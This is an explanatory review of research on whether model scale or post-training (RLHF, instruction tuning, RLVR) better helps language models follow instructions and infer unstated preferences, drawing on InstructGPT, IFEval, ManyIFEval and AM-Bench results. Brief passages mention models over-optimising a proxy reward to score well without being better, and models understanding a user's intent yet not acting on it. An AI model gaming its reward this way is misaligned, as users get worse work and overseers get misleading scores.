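# Do larger and better-trained language models understand what people want? The evidence on instructions, ambiguity and unstated preferences

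## What counts as following an instruction or inferring an unstated preference?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. People use these models to draft letters, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer, usually starting with a short typed request called a prompt. The prompt rarely states everything the person wants, so a useful model has to follow it and also infer much of what it leaves out. Since 2022, researchers have measured how well models do both, and have tried to determine how much of the improvement comes from making models larger and how much from training them differently.

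The answer matters for safety as well as convenience. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) aimed to make models act on their users' intentions, including implicit ones such as not being misled. Some people who worry about AI expect models that understand intent better to be safer, because a system that takes an order too literally, or misses a limit that everyone took for granted, can do harm even when the user means none. Others answer that a model might understand what its user wants and still not act on it, because its training has made some other response more likely. On this view, better scores on tests of understanding are evidence of ability, but not of how a model will use it.

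### From base model to assistant

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next token throughout an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters slightly wherever the prediction is wrong. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text.

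A language model can continue a prompt without answering it. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has 405 billion parameters, named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a model of the same size with further training, responded as if to a question. It named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

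That further training is called post-training, which covers everything after pretraining that shapes how a model responds to requests. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model is still trained to predict the next token, but on pairs of instructions and good responses.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using judgments of whole responses. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any response. The language model then produces many responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Lambert points out that this teaches a model what to avoid as well as what to produce, while instruction tuning teaches only what to produce. He also warns that the reward model is only a proxy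 for what people want, so too much training to raise its scores can yield responses that score well without being any better.

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR works like RLHF, but replaces the reward model with a program that checks something about the response, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether a text obeys an instruction that a program can test. It has since become a leading way to improve models at mathematics and code. It may also have side effects, and *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists a drift away from instructions among them.

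Scale can mean a model's number of parameters or its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. The two often rise together, but a developer can also increase compute alone by training a small model on far more text. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) call a model larger if it took more compute to train, whether the extra compute went into parameters or data.

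### One request, five abilities

Suppose someone types: "Write a note to my neighbours about the party on Saturday, 80 words at most."

The word limit is an explicit constraint that a program can check by counting words. A note of 81 words fails, even if it is charming. Obeying the limit requires some control over length but no insight into the person.

The request is ambiguous about the note's purpose, which could be to invite the neighbours or to warn them about the noise. A model has to choose between these readings from whatever clues it has. The user probably wants a warning if they complained a few messages earlier that twenty guests are coming to a flat with room for twelve.

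Without such a clue, it may be best to ask. The request is also underspecified in a second way, because it omits the hours of the party, which the note needs. A model can guess, leave a blank for the user to fill, or ask. Asking well is a separate ability, because a model can detect both readings and still pick one without asking, and because answering a question takes the user's time. It is worth asking whether the note is an invitation or a warning, but not which typeface to use or anything the user has already answered.

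Almost anyone who sent this request would also expect the note to be polite and not to include an invented finishing time or telephone number. These requirements go unstated because they are obvious, and since most people share them, a model can in principle learn them from text in general.

An unstated preference is specific to one person. One user might sign notes to neighbours with a first name and find exclamation marks childish, while another puts three in every line. The model can't tell which style is right from general knowledge of such notes. It has to infer the preference correctly from evidence about the user, such as earlier notes. The line between unstated preferences and unstated requirements is blurred in practice (some buildings require a surname on the note), but an expectation counts as a requirement if most people making the same request would share it.

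A single overall score can hide a failure in one of these abilities behind success in another. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks for agents (models that work through many steps with software tools) and wrote a complete version of each, plus six versions in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. For example, one version replaced a precise request to count the lines of a file with a request for a suitable summary, and another named the file but not what to produce. Programs then checked separately whether the agent had finished the intended job and whether it had kept to the constraints. Unclear goals lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points compared with the complete version. Unclear constraints lowered it by only 2.1 points but lowered the compliance rate by 73.0 points, so measuring completion alone would have shown almost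 no problem.

The marking was strict, though. The programs checked whether agents followed rules that the request no longer mentioned. Breaking such a rule may show a lack of understanding, depending on whether an ordinary user would have expected the agent to know better. Users would expect an agent not to open a store of passwords, but other restrictions are less obvious. Agents that stopped to ask a question also received no reply, so their task counted as unfinished even if the question was a good one.

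### Who decides whether a response is good

The oldest method is to show people two responses and ask which they prefer. It captures qualities that nobody knows how to write down, and it produced the best-known result in this field: human judges preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters that was trained to follow instructions over one with 175 billion that was not. The method's weakness is that the results depend on who does the choosing. Ouyang and colleagues, who hired 40 contractors, acknowledge that their procedure fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly those contractors and the researchers. A contractor judging the note to the neighbours did not write the request, so they have to guess about the party.

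A program check is inexpensive to run and gives the same verdict every time. IFEval, a widely used test of instruction following, consists entirely of constraints that a program can verify. But a program checks only what its rule covers, so the word "party" repeated eighty times passes the check on the length of the note. More elaborate checkers, like those in *AM-Bench*, inspect files and records of the agent's actions, but somebody still has to foresee each requirement and write it down. In RLVR, developers can also use the same kind of check as the reward in training, so a high score may reflect practice on that kind of constraint more than a general grasp of instructions.

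Many researchers now use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of another. It can assess tone and relevance at little cost. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cites a result in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, matched human preferences between chat assistants over 80 per cent of the time, about as often as human annotators match each other. But judges can be biased. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which judges favoured a response because of its position or length, or because the judge's own model had written it. The direction of the bias can also vary between judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the models tested preferred longer responses, but one, Claude Sonnet 4, preferred shorter ones. These biases can distort comparisons of training methods. Lambert names a bias towards length as a known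 hazard of RLHF, so if the judge also prefers longer responses, RLHF could appear to improve understanding when it has only made the answers longer.

### Why size is hard to isolate

For many leading models, nobody outside the company can run the obvious experiment of plotting performance against size. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, training data size and training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies and gave six of them, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, no points for basic information about their models, a category that includes size.

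Outsiders can estimate how many parameters a model has from the obscure facts it recalls. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) argues that a model can't work out the founding year of an obscure journal by reasoning. It has to store the year, and storage takes parameters, so the number of such facts it recalls indicates its minimum size. Li calibrated the method on 93 open-weight models, whose parameter counts are published, and found that the estimates were uncertain by about a factor of three in either direction. An estimate of 300 billion parameters is therefore compatible with anything from 100 to 900 billion, which is precise enough for a rough ranking but far too imprecise for plotting a curve.

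Knowing the models' sizes does not solve the problem either, because newer models also differ from older ones in other ways. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) found that open-weight base models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters performed about as well as the previous generation's base models with 14, 32 and 72 billion, respectively. The developers had doubled the amount of pretraining text and changed its mixture. Their tests covered knowledge, mathematics, code and languages, but not the abilities at issue here. Post-training alone can change results just as visibly. Lambert reports that the Allen Institute for AI raised the average benchmark score of its small model OLMoE from 35 to 48 by updating the post-training while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged.

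Li goes further and argues that skills such as reasoning and instruction following fit into fewer parameters with each generation, while facts do not. The claim about facts has direct support, since Li found no significant trend over time in the parameters needed to store them across 100 models with known release dates. The claim about instruction following relies on an earlier estimate that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If that holds, a comparison of an old large model with a new small one reflects their release dates as much as their sizes.

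Within-family comparisons are better evidence. They compare models of different sizes from one developer and one generation, so the data, design and training recipe are roughly the same. Qwen3, with eight models from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, is well suited to this, but its models still differ in training as well as size. Its developers gave the largest models several stages of instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained the smaller ones largely by distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one, and they report that this worked much better than reinforcement learning. A small Qwen3 model therefore gets some of its behavior from a large one, and the gap between the two may understate the effect of size. Comparing the base models avoids this problem, but those models have not yet been trained to follow instructions.

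Even within a model family, "size" can be ambiguous. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters, but its mixture-of-experts design activates only 22 billion of them for each token. Which number matters may depend on the task. Li found that the total predicts factual recall better than the active count does. And when models of different sizes are trained on the same amount of text, the larger one also uses more compute, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of size from that of compute.

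Some within-family evidence consists of only two points. *AM-Bench* includes two such pairs, one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A pair can show a difference but not the shape of a trend, which is sometimes strange.

McKenzie and colleagues held a public contest for tasks that exhibit inverse scaling, where performance falls as scale rises, and awarded prizes to eleven. One task was to copy a sentence with its spelling mistake intact, which larger models did less reliably than small ones. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then tested the eleven tasks on PaLM, a Google model family that reached 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of the contest's models. On six tasks, performance fell and then recovered as scale rose, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. The recovery was often partial, and on several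 tasks the largest model still did no better than the smallest. Performance can also improve at first and then decline. Comparing only two models can therefore mislead, because whether the larger one does better can depend on where the two fall on the curve.

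## Why was a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred to one with 175 billion?

Both models in this comparison were versions of GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. Ouyang and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-3 (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters) to follow instructions, and called the results InstructGPT. The judges preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

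OpenAI recruited its contractors, about 40 in all, through Upwork and Scale AI. It screened candidates by having them flag sensitive text, rank model outputs and write responses to delicate prompts, and it favoured those whose judgments matched the researchers'. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out an early InstructGPT model on OpenAI's website. To train that early model, the contractors had to write the first instructions themselves, because customers rarely sent any to GPT-3. In nearly half of their prompts, customers asked the model to write something, such as a story or an advertisement.

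The training had three steps. The first was instruction tuning. Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.

The second step produced the reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. Every ranking yields many pairs (nine responses make 36), and training adjusted the reward model to minimise a loss over those pairs. For a single prompt, the loss is:

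$$L_x(\theta) = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{(a,\,b)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,a) - r_\theta(x,b)\big)$$

The sum covers every pair of responses to the prompt $x$, where $a$ is the response the contractor preferred and $b$ is the other. The reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $a$ the score $r_\theta(x,a)$. $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that the contractor preferred $a$. This probability is 0.5 if the scores are equal and about 0.88 if $a$ leads by two points. The loss shrinks as the model assigns more probability to the choices contractors made. The $K$ ranked responses form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, and dividing by that number prevents a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

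The third step was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 customer prompts, with no further human labels. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the parameters of the instruction-tuned model to increase this objective:

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\Big[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta\big(\log p_\phi(y\mid x) - \log p_0(y\mid x)\big)\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p_\phi(z)\big]$$

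The model in training has parameters $\phi$ and gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $p_\phi(y\mid x)$. The instruction-tuned model that PPO started from gives that response with probability $p_0(y\mid x)$. Each $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, the first over prompts and the model's own responses to them, and the second over passages $z$ of pretraining text.

The term $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The term with $\beta$ is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting point, which limits how far the model can exploit mistakes in the reward model. With $\beta$ at 0.02, making a response 100 times as probable as before lowers the reward by about 0.09 points.

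The last term, weighted by $\gamma = 27.8$, rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. Ouyang and colleagues added it because reinforcement learning had made the models worse at reading comprehension and translation. In a test on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, training on pretraining text largely restored the lost performance, while making the KL penalty 100 times as strong did not.

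Training the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

### What the judges preferred

The test used prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Contractors compared each model's responses with those of a baseline, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with only instruction tuning. On this measure, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did better than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without that tuning.

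InstructGPT was still preferred when GPT-3 was given a better prompt. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before the user's instruction, so that GPT-3 would respond to the instruction and not just continue it. They used a few-shot prompt, which includes a few worked examples. When contractors compared the 175-billion-parameter models directly, they preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, and to GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt 71 per cent of the time. So part of GPT-3's deficit came from continuing instructions instead of responding to them, which a few examples could partly fix without any training. That fits the view that post-training mainly brings out ability a base model already has, but it doesn't establish it.

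Contractors also answered yes-or-no questions about each response. InstructGPT kept to explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did, and attempted the wrong task less often. When summarising a text or answering questions from it, InstructGPT invented content in 21 per cent of outputs, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. These ratings make it less likely that the judges were only responding to a pleasant tone. However, the researchers pooled results from models of different sizes, so the headline figures don't measure the 1.3-billion-parameter model separately.

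To check whether InstructGPT had just learned the tastes of its 40 contractors, the researchers hired a second group from the same agencies who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The researchers also split the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for the groups they had trained on. Contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, so there was little room to do better. The model had therefore not overfitted to individuals, though people recruited in the same way may share tastes that other users don't.

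The kind of training data mattered a great deal. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) had rewritten 62 existing datasets as instructions, for example by asking whether a film review was positive or negative, and called the model they trained on them FLAN. Other researchers had built a similar collection called T0. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection, contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 version 79 per cent. The FLAN and T0 versions did no better than GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt.

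The researchers' explanation is that the public datasets consist largely of tasks that are easy to mark. Classification and question answering made up only about 18 per cent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. This is good evidence that training on just any instructions is not enough. But InstructGPT was also trained on the same kinds of request it was tested on, which may explain some of its advantage.

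There are some signs that InstructGPT learned more than this. About 96 per cent of its training data was in English, and little of it was code. Yet when the researchers asked in French for a story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one, while GPT-3 produced several more requests for stories. When they asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 offered four multiple-choice answers, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that was not quite correct. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, so the examples don't measure how often it occurs. They also note that InstructGPT often replied in English to a request in another language.

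InstructGPT also failed in ways that suggest a shallow grasp of requests. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the 175-billion-parameter version accepted the premise and offered several theories. The researchers suspect this happened because few training prompts contained a false premise. The model also did worse when a request combined several constraints, such as listing ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

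### A trained small model against an untrained large one

The two models differed in both size and training. For these judges and these requests, the training mattered more than a hundredfold difference in parameters. The comparison does not show that a small model does as well as a large one with the same training.

InstructGPT allows a fairly clean comparison between model sizes, because all three sizes learned from the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. In the paper's chart, judges preferred the larger InstructGPT models more often, and the largest beat the shared baseline 73.4 per cent of the time. However, the researchers add that InstructGPT performed slightly worse at larger sizes on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

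On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, an automatic scorer rated 28.5 per cent of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model's answers both true and informative, rising to 46.4 per cent at 6 billion and 68.9 per cent at 175 billion. GPT-3 scored 19.3, 18.6 and 25.1 per cent at the same sizes. Size seems to have helped much more once a model had been trained to follow instructions. The automatic scores exaggerated the benefit of that training, as the researchers acknowledge, and human graders found the 1.3-billion InstructGPT model slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

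The prompts probably also put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because they came from people who were already using an instruction-following model and so wrote plain instructions. The researchers therefore repeated the evaluation with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly, which answers this objection fairly well.

The bigger limitation is that preference is not accuracy. On standard benchmarks without examples in the prompt, the small InstructGPT model was far behind the large GPT-3:

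| Benchmark | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | InstructGPT, 175 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: choosing a plausible continuation (% correct) | 55.2 | 80.7 | 78.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0: answering from a passage (overlap with the correct answer) | 45.5 | 59.9 | 64.3 |
| DROP: reasoning about figures in a passage (overlap with the correct answer) | 14.7 | 15.2 | 27.5 |
| French to English translation (overlap with a reference translation) | 25.8 | 34.3 | 38.9 |

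The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model also scored below GPT-3 on three of the four, so the training hurt performance even at the largest size. A customer who wants a story about a bear at the beach may not notice, but someone who needs a figure from a report would be better off with GPT-3, if they can get it to answer the question.

### Where size mattered more than training

A small experiment from the same year reverses the ranking. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) tested whether models could correct a text when told what was wrong with it. They generated sentences containing up to ten insults along with the words "nice person", then asked models to remove one, two or three particular insults and change nothing else. One example called someone a jerk, a nice person and an idiot, and the model had to remove "jerk" but leave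 "idiot". A program counted a response as correct only if it matched the expected sentence exactly.

The percentages of correct answers were as follows. The sizes given for the three smaller models are outside estimates, because OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of the models it sold.

| | About 350 million | About 1.3 billion | About 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 8.7 | 38.5 |
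| InstructGPT | 1.6 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 35.6 |

Here the 1.3-billion InstructGPT model scored 2.5 per cent and the 175-billion GPT-3 scored 38.5 per cent. Training made no clear difference at the largest size, since the 175-billion InstructGPT model scored 35.6 per cent and the gap is small enough to be chance. The prompt probably helped GPT-3, because it ended with the opening words of the corrected sentence, so continuing the text was the right response. The models then only had to make a precise edit, which the largest ones alone managed with any regularity, though they still failed more than half the time.

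Scheurer and colleagues also had the two 175-billion-parameter models summarise Reddit posts, and compared the results with summaries written by people. GPT-3's summaries were preferred to the human ones 19 per cent of the time, and InstructGPT's 35 per cent. At the same model size, training therefore improved the ratings for writing but not the accuracy of removing a word. The sample was only 100 posts, and one member of the research team judged them all.

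The FLAN experiments raise a different doubt about whether instruction tuning helps small models with new types of task. Wei and colleagues grouped their datasets by type of task and tested models on types withheld entirely from instruction tuning, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They did this with models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Instruction tuning improved performance on the withheld tasks for the two largest models but worsened it for those with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

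They tentatively suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up the smaller models' whole capacity, while the larger models had room left to learn how to follow instructions in general. Another of their experiments supports the claim about larger models. When they trained the 137-billion-parameter model on the same tasks without the instructions, it did substantially worse on new types of task, so its gains did not come just from practising many tasks.

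Instruction tuning hurt an 8-billion-parameter model in FLAN's tests, while InstructGPT's training clearly helped a 1.3-billion-parameter one. Differences between the tests may explain this. FLAN measured accuracy on types of task the model had not been trained on, whereas InstructGPT measured preference on requests from the same stream of customer requests used in training. A small model could learn to handle familiar kinds of request well and still carry little over to unfamiliar ones. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by giving the same small model both kinds of training and then both kinds of test. The FLAN result is also from 2021, and its threshold of somewhere between 8 and 68 billion parameters applies to one model family and one collection of tasks.

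### Newer comparisons of small and large models

The nearest recent equivalent uses much harder questions than OpenAI's customers asked. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) contains 236 questions collected from linguists, philosophers and literary scholars. In one, somebody says they have a lot of backstory to tell and gets the reply "Drop the lore man", which could mean either "tell it" or "leave it out". A full answer has to explain both readings. Experts scored the responses against a reference answer.

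Ministral 3 14B Instruct, a post-trained model with 14 billion parameters, earned 34.9 per cent of the available marks. DeepSeek V3 Base, with 671 billion parameters and no post-training, earned 2.7 per cent. As in 2022, the smaller post-trained model did better than the larger base model. The 14-billion-parameter base model earned 2.5 per cent, and the post-trained DeepSeek V3 earned 40.5 per cent. Post-training therefore added more than 30 points at either size, while the larger model scored only 0.2 points higher than the smaller one without post-training and 5.6 points higher with it. The two models come from different developers, so the 5.6-point difference is not due to size alone.

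The conditions favoured the trained models. Foster and colleagues gave the base models a shorter answer limit and no worked examples, and OpenAI's experiment had already shown how much examples can help a base model. The experts could also see which model had written each answer, which could have biased their grades. A base model that scores 2.7 per cent may know a good deal about language but not produce an essay on it when asked. The size of the gap is therefore hard to interpret, although grading bias or the length limit is unlikely to explain all of it.

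When both models have had post-training, the larger one usually does better. *From Small to Large* (2026) paired a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers and tested them on 3,076 medical questions. The larger models were more accurate by 8.7 percentage points on average. Their lead ranged from 10.8 points on one set of questions to 1.3 on another, where DeepSeek's smaller model beat its larger one. Because these questions test medical knowledge and reasoning more than the ability to interpret a request, the results show that size still improves accuracy, but not that it makes a model better at understanding what a user means.

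Post-training does not improve everything, either. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) tested 42 models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, in many languages. Larger models were better at telling the two apart, but post-trained models did worse than their base versions.

Base models also did better at reproducing the spread of opinion among survey respondents. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compared the probabilities that base and post-trained Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters gave to each possible answer, and the base model was closer to the human results at every size. The largest base model's probabilities came out nearly equal across the options, perhaps because the order of the options swayed it, so the researchers used free-text answers for their main comparison, and the base models did better on those too.

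## Do larger models satisfy more of the constraints a program can check?

A program can check constraints such as word limits, so tests of them do not depend on the tastes of human judges. Larger models usually do better on these tests than smaller ones from the same family, but the clearest gains appear among small models. Among the larger models in one family, a nearly sixfold increase in parameters made almost no difference. The number of constraints in the prompt often affects performance more than model size does.

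### How IFEval scores a response

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the standard test of this kind. Each of its 541 prompts combines an ordinary task, such as writing a blog post, with one to three instructions drawn from 25 types. Some types set a length, such as a minimum number of words or an exact number of paragraphs. Others require or forbid particular words, ban commas, require capital letters throughout, specify the closing phrase or ask for JSON, a format that other software can read.

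Zhou and colleagues attached randomly chosen instructions to the tasks and removed the illogical combinations, which they found using a language model. They then used a language model to reword the remaining prompts and checked each one by hand. Without the rewording, a model might do well by recognising one stock phrasing of an instruction.

Suppose a user asks for a note to the neighbours about Saturday's party, in at most 30 words, without commas, and ending with exactly "Earplugs are available." The model opens with the line "Sure, here is a note:" and then writes "We are having a party on Saturday evening and it may be loud. Please knock if it becomes too much. Earplugs are available." It puts asterisks around the last sentence to make it bold.

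Under strict scoring, the program checks the response unchanged. The response meets the word limit, with 28 words, but it breaks the ban on commas because it has one after "Sure", and it fails the ending check because its last characters are asterisks. The model has followed one instruction out of three.

Zhou and colleagues added loose scoring to allow for slips like these. The program also checks versions of the response without the first line, the last line, the bold and italic marks, or any combination of these. That makes eight versions including the original, and an instruction counts as followed if any of them follows it. Removing the first line removes the comma, and removing the asterisks fixes the ending, so the note now passes on all three instructions.

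Loose scoring can also be too lenient. If the limit had been 25 words, the note would still have passed because it has only 23 words without its first line, even though the user would have received 28. The researchers therefore use the loose score to supplement the strict one.

Under either method, instruction-level accuracy is the share of all instructions that the model followed. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which it followed every instruction. Under strict scoring, the note gets credit for following one instruction, but the prompt counts as a failure. Prompt-level accuracy is usually closer to what a user needs, because a note that is short enough but ends wrongly still has to be fixed.

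In 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6 per cent of IFEval's instructions under strict scoring, and it followed every instruction in 76.9 per cent of the prompts. PaLM 2 S, a small version of a Google model, scored 55.8 and 43.1 per cent. Loose scoring raised these figures by about two to four points. Zhou and colleagues warn that the two models are not directly comparable because they differ so much in size. The models also had different developers and training, so the gap in their scores does not measure the effect of size.

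### Why IFEval stopped separating strong models

Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (September 2024) found in *EUREKA* that instruction following was improving faster than the other language abilities they tested, and that most models now followed more than 75 per cent of instructions. They suggested that heavy investment in instruction tuning might be the reason, but did not test this.

They also ran Gemini 1.5 Pro three times on the same sample of IFEval prompts, with the randomness in its output set as low as possible, and the outcomes differed between runs in 14 per cent of cases. Scores for individual categories of instruction could change by one to four points from run to run.

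The leading models' scores were soon closer together than that. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) cites IFEval scores published by DeepSeek of 86.1 for DeepSeek-V3, 84.3 for GPT-4o and 84.1 for Qwen2.5-72B. The three were far apart on harder tests. When asked to follow six style rules while writing a short program, GPT-4o followed all six 68 per cent of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 11 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 1 per cent. IFEval therefore no longer distinguished between models that differed a great deal in practice.

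These three models date from 2024, and stronger ones have appeared since, so scores have even less room to rise. Newer models may also have been trained on the test prompts. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, notes that IFEval's prompts have been public since 2023 and that several later benchmarks reuse them.

### Why ten instructions are much harder than one

Developers often give language models far more than three instructions. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions for agents that averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. According to Kutomanov, even the best model in that study completely followed fewer than 30 per cent of these instructions.

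Probability alone explains part of the difficulty. If a model follows each instruction with probability $p$, and success on one has no bearing on success on another, then it follows all $n$ of them with probability

$$P(\text{all } n) = p^n$$

At $p = 0.95$, a model follows all ten instructions about 60 per cent of the time and all twenty about 36 per cent. Raising $p$ to 0.98 adds only three percentage points on a test with one instruction per prompt, but it raises the chance of following all ten from 60 to 82 per cent.

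Harada and colleagues built a benchmark called ManyIFEval that can be used to check this formula. They took 216 tasks from IFEval and wrote ten versions of each, with one to ten instructions. Because the tasks stay the same, a change in the score comes from the instructions and not from a harder task. They used 15 of IFEval's instruction types and combined only instructions that a single response could satisfy together.

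The table shows five models' results in per cent. Both predictions use the formula with $n = 10$, but one uses $p$ from prompts with a single instruction and the other uses $p$ from prompts with ten.

| Model | Followed a single instruction | Followed each instruction among ten | All ten, predicted from the single-instruction rate | All ten, predicted from the rate among ten | All ten, measured |
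|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 | 93 | 60 | 48 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 85 | 54 | 20 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95 | 75 | 60 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91 | 74 | 39 | 5 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80 | 55 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The formula predicts well when $p$ is measured on the ten-instruction prompts and badly when it is measured on the single-instruction ones. Harada and colleagues found the same with a more careful version that gives each instruction its own success rate. Its predictions for ten instructions were off by an average of 34 percentage points when it used rates from single-instruction prompts, and by 2 points when it used rates from ten-instruction prompts.

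So when a prompt contains more instructions, the chances of failure compound, as the formula describes, and the model also becomes less reliable on each instruction. This second effect varies a great deal between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B were equally good at following one instruction, but when they were given ten, Claude's success rate on each instruction fell by only two points, while Qwen's fell by twenty. Claude therefore followed all ten about half the time, and Qwen almost never did.

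A language model would have been an unreliable way to check whether responses meet these constraints. In a test by Harada and colleagues, GPT-4o marked 66 per cent of responses to prompts with ten instructions as following all of them, while the programs marked 21 per cent.

Given one instruction at a time, GPT-4o always added a title or avoided commas when told to. But it wrote the required number of sentences only 73 per cent of the time, and used a letter the required number of times only 62 per cent of the time. A model that writes eleven sentences instead of twelve has probably understood the request but lost count. Scores on these tests therefore measure control over the output as well as comprehension, and a larger model could improve at either.

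### How much size helps

Harada and colleagues' results include one pair of models from the same family, the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Two other studies add more such pairs. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on prompts with one to twelve constraints drawn from 36 types. One example prompt asks for a three-paragraph essay on renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", contains no word longer than eight letters, and mentions "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules.

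The table gives the percentage of responses that satisfied every instruction.

| Models | Test | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion parameters | Harada and colleagues, 1 instruction | 80 | 91 |
| | 5 instructions | 8 | 37 |
| | 10 instructions | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen, 27 and 35 billion | Eliav, 10 rules | 58.8 | 72.5 |
| | 20 rules | 35.0 | 45.0 |
| | 40 rules | 9.4 | 10.0 |
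| Llama 3.1, 70 and 405 billion | Vasileva, 1 to 12 constraints | 11.6 | 12.4 |

The larger Gemma model did much better, and its advantage was greatest when the number of instructions was in the middle of the range. Even the smaller model usually succeeded with one instruction, and both models almost always failed to follow every instruction when given ten. The larger model still followed 74 per cent of the individual instructions in that case, compared with 55 per cent for the smaller one. A test that counted only complete success with ten instructions would therefore show little difference between them.

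The two Llama 3.1 models scored within 0.8 points of each other, a difference small enough to be chance, even though one has nearly six times as many parameters as the other. The smaller model satisfied 44.6 per cent of individual constraints and the larger one 46.4 per cent. Other models did far better on the test, so it was not simply too hard to show a difference.

These pairs suggest that size helps a lot at a few billion parameters and very little beyond 70 billion. They cannot show at what size the benefit levels off, because the model families and the tests both differ. The Qwen pair adds little evidence about the sizes in between, because its two models are so close in size that some other difference could easily explain why the 35-billion-parameter one did better with ten and twenty rules.

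Differences between releases can be much larger. In Vasileva's test, published in August 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 satisfied every constraint in 31.6 per cent of prompts and its successor, Opus 4.7, in 49.6 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in 18.8 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 64.2 per cent, the highest score in the study. The models' sizes have not been published, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from larger models, though the Llama result suggests that a larger model alone would not be enough.

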